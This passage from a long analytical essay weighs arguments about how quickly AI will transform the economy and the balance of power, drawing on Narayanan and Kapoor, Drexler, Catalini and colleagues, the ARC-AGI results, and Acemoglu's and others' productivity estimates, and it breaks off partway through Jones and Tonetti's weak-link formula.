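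The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends entirely on this prediction. If AI can do everything people can do, and do it better, no jobs will be left. He thinks companies can build such AI by paying people to record themselves at work and training the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that much of what organisations know is unwritten. Recordings would miss whatever workers never say or show. Still, companies could record hundreds of occupations at once, so the recording need not take decades.

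Laws and habits could delay the use of even a machine able to do every job. Narayanan and Kapoor do not forecast what would happen after such a delay. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have thought usefully about factories but could not have predicted computers.

### Whether AI could shorten the later stages

An electric motor couldn't install itself or redesign the factory around it, but AI might. It might also reach users faster, because a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. In their *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a model is not the same as using it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users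 chose them on any given day.

They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but their own example suggests the effect can be larger. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so users didn't have to learn which one to pick, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically.

AI could also do some of the work of adoption, such as writing the software that connects a model to a firm's records, training the staff and redrafting procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to answering this when they argue that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better AI can't remove them. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to prepare more arguments, each side has more to answer, and the client may save nothing, even with a more capable model.

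This argument is persuasive about courts, regulators and competitors but less so about products. To show that applications take a lot of work, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that social media companies need about a million lines of code around the models that recommend posts. AI agents can now do much of that kind of work, as the 500,000-line translation project showed. In the invented example above, making the first three stages ten times faster would cut the total from 30 years to 21, because the 20 years of reorganisation would remain unless AI required less of it.

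Firms might have to change very little to use an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does. They give a recruit a password and a few weeks with experienced colleagues, without reorganizing the business. Cotra thinks AI companies could develop such a learner mostly in the laboratory. In her illustration, after ten million rounds of various video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Meanwhile, the companies might use their best systems for AI research and neglect other products. The outside world would then see little change for years, followed by a great deal at once. Cotra also suspects that today's systems are unreliable because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors. If so, much of the unreliability could disappear quickly.

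Narayanan replied that AI would have to learn much of this inside real organisations, doing real tasks. He and Kapoor also doubt that firms could use any AI worker without testing it and fitting it into existing work. But he told Cotra that a long delay was only the most likely outcome in his view, and he named evidence that would change his mind. One example was an AI that learned a practical skill, such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the laboratory. Another was a general assistant that could book flights and send emails well enough for people to want to use it. He would also consider it strong evidence if AI companies let their systems lead teams and spend large sums.

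Narayanan (2026) made the framework's main exception explicit in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. He defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the continuity, such as AI that improves itself. The *Guide* had mentioned only in a footnote that self-improvement would make the thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan still maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

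Cotra's remaining objection is that some effects don't need wide adoption. AI can't replace all human workers until even the most cautious hospitals and law firms accept it, but one user may be enough to cause a disaster. The obstacles that slow AI's spread through the economy, such as regulatory approval, would do little to stop someone who wants to make a dangerous virus. Narayanan agrees that the world is badly prepared for pandemics but thinks it unclear how much AI adds to the danger. He would rather have governments screen orders for the necessary materials than stop AI development. When Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could guide school pupils through making smallpox, he said he could accept some form of pause, provided that freely downloadable models were not equally capable.

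## The case that AI could be a game changer without reaching human level

Cotra's point that one user may be enough to cause a disaster is part of a wider argument that the world could change drastically while machines still lack many human abilities. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described three kinds of system that would probably count as transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The first could do all the work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. The second could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people. The third is an application of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes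 powerful enough to drive the transition.

None of these requires every human ability, but the first two require a great many of them. An AI that replaced all the scientists in one field might be unable to sell houses, but it would have to plan, experiment and learn much as they do. Karnofsky specified that the AI must do the research unaided to exclude the AI of 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

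A much narrower ability could also matter, for example in surveillance. Suppose a government records ten million phone calls a day, each lasting five minutes. Listening to them all would take more than 100,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software that transcribes speech and flags suspicious remarks could replace most of them, even if it could do nothing else. Karnofsky was unsure whether a big advance in surveillance would count as transformative and thought it would depend on the details.

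### Levels of transformation

His doubt is partly about size. Open Philanthropy later stressed that it meant something far larger than what most people mean by a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) allows for smaller changes by distinguishing three levels of change. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

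| Level | What changes | Historical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of life, permanently | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms that change how states fight |
| Transformative | Most important areas of life, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity | Language models in use throughout the economy |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human welfare and progress | The Industrial Revolution | Systems that together do most paid work |

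Karnofsky's definition covers only radical transformation. A technology that causes a smaller change need not go on to cause a larger one. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed war without leading to broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think radical change could come without any smaller change beforehand as a warning.

The case for today's systems is strongest for changes to particular areas of society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find it plausible that wider use of existing AI could permanently change policing, privacy or war, even without further technical progress. They add that whether surveillance helps authoritarian governments permanently suppress dissent depends more on politics than on technology.

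### Many services instead of one agent

Radical change might also come from many limited systems working together. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task a system performs for a client, such as translating a letter or steering a car. The system may be far better than any person at that task and unable to do anything else.

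The collection of services grows because some of them develop others. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a rare kind of scan. One service collects the doctors' requirements, another proposes designs, another trains candidates, and another looks for cases where they fail. The hospital receives a fixed product. The developer then uses its mistakes there and at other hospitals to produce and send out a better version. No system has to modify itself or pursue any goal beyond its own task.

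Drexler contrasted this with a general agent, a single AI that improves itself and acts on its own goals. He argued that companies and armies want designs, translations and victories, and that if services can supply all of these, there is little practical reason to build something harder to control.

But services that cover every task may already amount to human-level AI. Drexler largely accepts this, writing that the "C" in CAIS is effectively the "G" in AGI. It makes no difference whether one system replaces people or ten thousand do. The hardest condition for the services to meet is learning new work as readily as a person does. If they need months and thousands of scans to produce the hospital's software, while a trainee doctor needs weeks and a few dozen scans, the collection falls short of human level, however many tasks it already covers.

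Only an unfinished collection of services could therefore be a game changer below human level. Its services might cover a third of cognitive work, then two thirds, and the effects at each stage would depend on which tasks they covered. Drexler lists computer hacking and military strategy among the possible services and warns that advanced services could empower people who want to do harm.

The industry has since developed differently. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and for leaving the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for every task. Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions.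 He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, but pointed out that developers still specialise their models through further training and instructions, which makes them cheaper and more reliable at particular jobs.

### If models stopped improving now

Developers could keep specialising models in this way even if no one ever trained a more capable one. Today's systems can already do more than people use them for, so some of their effect is still to come. This argument from unused capability doesn't depend on a forecast about future research.

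Much would still change after such a freeze. Firms that make little use of the models could use them more. Engineers could connect them to company records and add automatic checks. Computing would probably keep getting cheaper, so the same models would cost less to run. A freeze might also encourage firms to reorganise, because a process designed around one model's weaknesses would no longer go out of date within months.

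How much all this would add depends on how much work the models can do reliably and how much of its cost they save. Suppose, with invented figures, that today's models could eventually halve the cost of tasks that make up 20% of all production costs. The economy could then produce the same goods with 10% less labour and capital, or about 11% more goods with the same amount. Annual growth would be about one percentage point higher if firms took ten years to get there, or about a third of a point higher if they took thirty. Growth would then return to its old rate.

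The history of factory electrification supports the longer period. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could have effects on the scale of electricity's much sooner, because it fits into information technology that firms already have. Even so, a one-time gain of 11% is very different from the Industrial Revolution, which started growth that has never stopped. Today's models might help scientists make discoveries that raise the figure, but unless such discoveries kept coming, the economy would end up larger without growing permanently faster. Unused capability is therefore a reasonable argument that AI could have economic effects as large as electricity's, but a weak argument for radical economic transformation.

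It could have narrow effects sooner. A government that wants to monitor phone calls doesn't have to wait for thousands of firms to reorganise.

### Work that people can check

Some of the unused capability may stay unused because nobody can tell whether the results are right. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) consider the exact point at which machines match people "moot". Machines search and recombine recorded knowledge on a scale that no person can, so they could transform the economy while remaining very unlike people. Catalini and colleagues think what matters is whether people can measure a piece of work and afford to check it. Measurable work is open to automation, no matter how prestigious it is or how much training it takes.

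The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and data accumulate, but the cost of checking the result falls much less, because checking takes human time and experience. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to draft a contract and an AI does it for $5. If another lawyer can check the AI's draft for $50, the client saves $445. If a proper check takes almost as long as it would take a lawyer to draft the contract, the client saves very little. And if mistakes would come to light only in a lawsuit years later, the client may be tempted to skip the check. The cost of checking also explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of AI-written code caught on first, since users can judge the results in seconds.

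The two costs divide work into four zones. The names are from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program with good tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A long-term investment plan |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking roof |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Bringing up a child |

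Catalini and colleagues worry most about runaway risk. A firm that skips checking its AI's work keeps the savings, while others bear part of the cost of its hidden mistakes. Using a second AI to check the first creates false confidence if both have the same blind spots. Human checkers may also become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, which firms automate. Measured output could then rise rapidly while becoming less and less useful to anyone.

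On this account, today's systems could transform fields where their work is easy to check, while even a superhuman system might add little where checking is impossible. This probably overstates the importance of checking, since patients can't verify a surgeon's decisions and rely instead on licences, track records and the right to sue. Suppliers of AI could offer similar guarantees, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell insurance against its mistakes. But track records will be less informative for AI than for surgeons as long as its abilities stay uneven and success on one case is weak evidence of success on the next.

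Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, or by early 2028. The need for people to check AI's work is a reason to doubt that date. If human attention is the limiting factor, firms will either adopt AI more slowly or adopt it without knowing whether it works.

### Why harm may need only one ability

Jones points out that the weak links that delay AI's economic gains may also make its dangers arrive sooner. AI has to improve nearly every necessary task to make the whole economy much more productive, but someone may be able to do serious damage by disabling only one. A supermarket, for example, needs stock, staff, electricity and a way to take payments. If its payment system became ten times faster, it would sell hardly any more food, but if the system failed, it would sell almost none.

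Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a malicious user might use to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. If the AI had no other exceptional skill, other tasks would still limit most of the economy. In the Stanford GSB podcast episode *Our AI Future* (2026), he said that AI either can already do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer or will be able to within about five years. If he is right, AI could have the ability he worries about long before it can do most other work.

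Attacks have weak links too, however. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attackers have a 90% chance of completing each of four, but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth, which is finding a way into the target's network. If the steps are independent, they succeed less than 1% of the time. With an AI that always finds a way in, they succeed 66% of the time. But if the AI perfects one of the other four steps instead, they still succeed less than 1% of the time. A single superhuman skill is therefore dangerous when the lack of that skill was what held attackers back. For example, a group that can't grow viruses may not benefit enough from an AI that designs them to carry out an attack.

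Societies are also less likely than a chain to fail when one part breaks. Banks keep backups, and power companies can route electricity around a broken line. When a payment system fails, the losses are large, but engineers restore it within a few days. The asymmetry is greatest for harm that spreads by itself or can't be reversed, such as an epidemic.

### Why the strategic answer can differ

For the same reasons, an AI can have a modest effect on the economy and a major effect on the balance of power. It changes the economy much only after millions of firms have found uses for it, whereas a single agency using it might gain an advantage for a whole state. Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent, because they changed relations between the great powers without being a general-purpose technology.

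Drexler separates "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", Bostrom's term for advantages that only one party can hold at a time. Two hostile states with equally good hacking systems each have a supercapability but not a superpower. So the strategic effect of today's systems depends heavily on who has them and for how long.

Some military uses of AI face the same delays that slow commercial ones. An army has to buy drones, train its soldiers and change its tactics. Attacks on computer networks need much less of this preparation, because the weapon is software and the target is already connected.

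Drexler thinks a well-prepared world could stay secure even against systems much more capable than today's. AI could plan attacks in simulation and test defences against them, and governments could then deploy the best defences before anyone tried a real attack. But hospitals, banks and power companies would have to install these defences, and each will do so at its own pace, while an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as a reason to expect gradual change, would therefore hold back the economic gains and the defences more than the attacks.

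## The case that today's systems only recognise patterns

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even from very capable AI, but other sceptics doubt that today's methods will produce such AI. The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and François Chollet have each argued that systems trained on examples fail on unfamiliar problems, don't learn while in use, and won't reach human level just by getting bigger. The economist Daron Acemoglu's argument is about AI's economic value. He thinks AI learns well where success is easy to measure, and that success in much paid work is hard to measure.

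A system's economic value need not depend on whether it can do more than recognise patterns. A system that could solve any new puzzle might still be of little use to a hospital, and one that only recognised patterns could be worth a great deal of money if enough paid work consisted of recurring patterns.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that a machine can give right answers without the abilities a person would need to find them. Chollet made a similar argument about chess programs. The paper describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen, but this didn't mean they could reason flexibly about anything else.

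There are similar reasons to be suspicious of language models. In medical tests that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unreliable when the cases were changed slightly. A model that can answer without the facts a question depends on must be using some other clue. In another experiment, people and models often agreed on how reliable various news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when told in the question that the evidence was uncertain.

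Commercial incentives make test scores harder to trust. As more money depends on the scores, developers have increasingly trained models on the tests themselves or on artificial examples that closely resemble them. Such models can perform worse in practice than they do on the tests.

In a March 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 76% of leading researchers thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) quote the survey in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature that defends the opposite view. LeCun objects to the goal of AGI as well as to the current method. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed concept, questions whether even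 people are truly general, and argues for specialised systems that adapt.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe failures mostly in models from 2025 or earlier, but researchers can test their argument on newer ones. If a system only matches patterns from its training, it should do badly on problems its developers couldn't have anticipated.

### Games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that remembering old solutions should help little. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few solved examples of a visual puzzle and has to work out the rule, which differs from puzzle to puzzle. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on the private puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. The winning systems can run offline, and the competition limits their computing power, so size alone does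 not explain the improvement. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and systems that adapt to a puzzle while solving it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. A system has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its moves without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In a hypothetical game, a player might discover that one key moves a block, that blocks of the same colour merge, and that merging them all opens the next level.

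To play, a model needs a harness, a program that shows it the game, passes on its moves and stores what it has worked out. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses two. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work. The choice of harness greatly affects scores, as results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* show.

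| OpenAI model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many news reports exaggerated the progress by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. OpenAI had already objected to that harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and compress long sessions.

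Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains knowledge of the games, though TNW's headline credits the harness instead of the model. The adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as a person playing the game would. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than without the adapter at maximum effort, so remembering earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do in a product that gives it such a memory. Other models may have been short of memory too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the vendor's own harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, though the company is advertising its product.

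Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it turned unfamiliar games into logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented. That is hard to describe as recalling similar pictures. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for the knowledge and examples a system starts with, and Astra started with far more text than anyone could read. Its developers may also have trained it on similar games, which would make the test less novel for Astra than it looks.

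ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it points out that the games are closed and deterministic, so they don't capture the complexity of the real world. The same move in the same position always has the same result, whereas a salesperson who repeats last week's successful pitch may fail. The claim that systems trained on examples fail on anything new is wrong as a general rule, but it may still be right about new situations in which other people react, the rules change, or nobody agrees on what counts as winning.

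### Mathematics and long tasks

Earlier doubts about AI's mathematical ability also look mistaken now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. OpenAI also says that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

Models had earlier proved some of the many conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that some of these were still open mainly because they were obscure, and that the models succeeded by rapidly searching and recombining known techniques. Obscurity can't explain why the cycle double cover conjecture stayed open. Recombination might explain how it was settled, but much human mathematics also recombines known techniques. If recombination is enough to settle a famous conjecture,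 we learn little about a system's limits by calling it a mere recombiner.

Proofs are unusual in that a mathematician or a program can check them, so a high score in mathematics is weaker evidence that a system can do work where mistakes are hard to detect.

Systems also tend to lose track of what they are doing in long tasks, a different weakness that METR's time horizons address. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Both have grown rapidly, which counts against the view that these systems would never manage longer tasks.

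But a system can have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and it completes half of all ten-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only a little over three hours, and its 99% horizon is about nine minutes. Real systems don't fail at such a constant rate, and some notice and correct their mistakes. The example still shows why a programmer who can run tests and try again may find such a system very useful, while a firm that needs the right answer the first time can trust it only with short tasks.

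### Learning from one job to the next

The sceptics' claim about learning on the job has held up better. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd listed things that the models of early 2026 still did worse than almost all people. They couldn't learn from experience that went back further than their context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once, which Todd put at roughly a week of work. They also couldn't manage a project that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They were bad at judging how confident to be, and at running a vending machine while someone was trying to cheat them.

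Some items on such lists soon become outdated. Todd also wrote that the best models couldn't beat *Pokémon*, a video game that children finish, but by July OpenAI had reported that Sol had completed one version. The game takes days to play, so this result also weakens the claim about long projects, although a game is much better defined than a decorating job.

The limit on learning is different because it follows from how these systems work. Training sets a model's weights, and using the model normally leaves them unchanged. During a task, the model can still learn from what is in its context window, as Astra did when it worked out the rules of each game. But it won't have those lessons next time unless someone saves them. Notes help, as the two harnesses show, but reading a long summary of past work is not the same as practice. Developers can train a new model on records of past work, but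 the records leave out what workers never write down, and the company has to wait for the new model.

The ability to adapt to change matters more for human-level AI than any single test score. A firm's procedures, customers and software change all the time, so a system that can't keep up needs people to retrain or correct it.

The claim that scaling alone won't lead to human-level AI is now difficult to test, since companies no longer rely on scaling alone. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as on the first stage of training. The researchers in the 2025 survey could therefore be right about scaling even if AI reached human level soon afterwards by other means. Newer models are also not better in every way. In December 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many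 respects, and he mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Chen and colleagues think the evidence was already sufficient in February 2026, months before Astra. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to treat machines the same way.

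Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the real people as human. The next level is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that hardly anyone would count as intelligent if we required the third.

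They argue that the usual objections don't rule out intelligence in models. People have false memories, so a model that invents facts could still be intelligent. It could also be intelligent without a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking did his work almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor would it need to act unprompted, because an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent if it answered them all correctly.

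Nature published at least two replies. One, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), was a short version of the argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. The other, Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), objects to treating people and models as equally mysterious. Vannacci argues that we have no alternative to calling the mind intelligent, because we don't fully understand how it produces its answers. But we know that a language model produces its answers by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour without supposing that it understands anything.

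Vannacci's argument fails because it would also imply that people aren't intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human thought completely as signals between cells. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't tell us what it had to learn to predict so well. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, concedes that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

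Philosophers continued the argument in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin imagined an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would behave intelligently without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine is intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers that irrelevant to the principle. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the comment to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does, not what it is made of.

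These objections are about whether a model thinks, but employers and armies care about what it can do. If Maudlin's table existed, it could take over any job that consists of exchanging messages, whether or not it understood them. Daniel Story's reply is more useful here. He pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, and then call it bias when critics mention something people can do and models can't.

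When critics say that a child needs far fewer examples than a model, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, where the rules stay the same, but an employee who needed ten times as long to learn each new procedure would be much worse at the job. So even if Chen and colleagues are right that today's models have general intelligence, it doesn't follow that the models could replace people.

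The question may not have a single answer. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the comment, describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of abilities, which today's systems have in one sense and lack in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call AI's uneven mix of abilities "strange intelligence". If, as Marcus argues, success on a test is weak evidence of other abilities, then a silly mistake is equally weak evidence that a system can't do something difficult.

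### How Acemoglu arrives at 0.66%

Acemoglu's argument about the value of AI does not depend on a theory of intelligence. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to make it. He uses Hulten's theorem, which says that when a task becomes cheaper, productivity rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the task's share of output. For example, cutting the cost of a task that makes up 2% of the economy by 10% raises productivity by about 0.2%.

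MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers needed for the calculation. They are easiest to follow in an example economy that produces $100 of goods and services.

- AI can affect tasks worth 20% of output, or $20.
- Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of these, or $4.60.
- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of these tasks, or $2.46.
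- AI saves 27% of that labour, or $0.66.

Productivity therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The 2024 working paper estimated about 0.7%, and the difference is due to a labour share of 57%.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. The experiments behind the 27% involved easy tasks, such as answering customers' questions, where a system can learn from clear examples of success. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. A manager who decides whether to close a factory, for instance, never finds out what would have happened otherwise. Acemoglu lowers his estimate to less than 0.53% to account for such tasks.

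Acemoglu's forecast is low mainly because he multiplies four fractions, each well below one. His claim that AI learns little without a clear measure of success reduces the predicted gain by only about a fifth. If every task were easy to learn, he would still predict a gain of only 0.66%.

### Ten times as much from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get 6.8% over ten years. The MIT Stone Center also compares both estimates with scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, the most extreme of which gives 13.4% by 2030.

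| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of these for which firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Saving | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Gain in productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

The gains in the last column are larger than simple multiplication would give, because Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, where a 55% fall in cost counts as 0.8. Their modest scenario gives a gain of only 0.7% over the six years, almost the same as Acemoglu's figure for ten years.

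Acemoglu differs most from Aghion and Bunel on the share of tasks that AI can affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up significantly. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study measured a share of tasks, not of output, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. This is the weakest step in their calculation, and it triples the result.

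Acemoglu's critics have a better case against his figure of 23% for the share of tasks for which AI is worth using. It comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, so Acemoglu in effect assumes that AI will not get any cheaper for ten years. The same study estimates that the share would reach about 50% after a decade if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halved every year. Prices have already fallen enough to make 23% look too low. But correcting this number alone would raise Acemoglu's estimate to only 1.4% with a share of 50%, or 2.3% with a share of 80%.

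Acemoglu estimated the saving by averaging experiments on writing and customer service. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%, which he had left out because its task was too narrow. Their formula gives between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, depending on which studies they use for each input. That range is probably their most useful result. They also made estimates by assuming that AI would do as much as earlier technologies did. A repeat of the American computer boom around 2000 would add 0.8 points a year to productivity growth, and a repeat of electrification in Europe would add 1.3. *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a more detailed model of how industries supply one another and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year.

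The experiments that Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel rely on all used AI from 2023 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to allow for better models. In experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, each year of progress in the best models cut task time by 8%. From this it derives an average productivity gain of 175%, which it multiplies by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% to get about 20% over the decade. But the calculation leaves out the share of those tasks for which AI is worth using, which Acemoglu puts at 23%. It also treats a gain in output per hour as a cut in cost, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each piece of work. Using that 64% saving and Acemoglu's 23% lowers the result to about 1.7%. Better models raise the estimate, but most of the jump to 20% comes from how the calculation was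 set up.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Acemoglu's 0.66% as evidence that today's systems lack general intelligence. The figure is a forecast, not a measurement of what AI has done, so it can't show this. Acemoglu calculated it by assuming that AI helps with a fifth of tasks and saves about a quarter of the labour in them, and those assumptions would be different for a more capable system.

Acemoglu's view is less reassuring about the balance of power than about the economy. If AI learns best where success is easy to measure, breaking into computers should be among the first skills it masters, because an attempt clearly succeeds or fails. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this skill. It is much harder to measure how well an AI judges whether an attack would start a war, so a state could have AI that is very good at hacking long before it has AI with good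 judgement about when to attack.

These estimates also can't be used to predict what human-level AI would do to an economy. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and it works well when AI makes a few per cent of tasks somewhat cheaper. If AI did almost all cognitive work, those tasks would become so cheap that their old share of the economy would be a poor guide to their effect. The gain would then depend on the tasks that machines still couldn't do, and on how much the rest of the economy relied on them.

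## How much depends on the last tasks people still do

In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti calculate how much an economy would gain if machines did some of its tasks for free while people still did the rest. They treat tasks as weak links, so a shortage of one limits output however plentiful the others are. Their formula shows how much of the benefit of automation would arrive early and how much would come only once the last few tasks were automated.

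### A workshop with three stages

In a workshop that handles one order at a time, each order might need an hour of office work, an hour of manual work and an hour on a machine. If an AI did the office work instantly, an order would take two hours instead of three, and the workshop could complete 50% more orders. No further improvement in office work could raise output beyond that, because the other two hours would remain.

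Jones and Tonetti describe a whole economy in a similar way:

1/Y^k = a₁/Y₁^k + a₂/Y₂^k + …, where k = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of work done on each task, and the a's are fixed weights for how important the tasks are. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. When σ is 0.5, k equals 1 and the equation describes the workshop, where each term is the time one stage takes.

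In a competitive economy, each task's share of this sum equals its share of total costs. Suppose that tasks making up a share s of costs become infinitely productive. Their terms shrink to zero, so the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Solving for Y, output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

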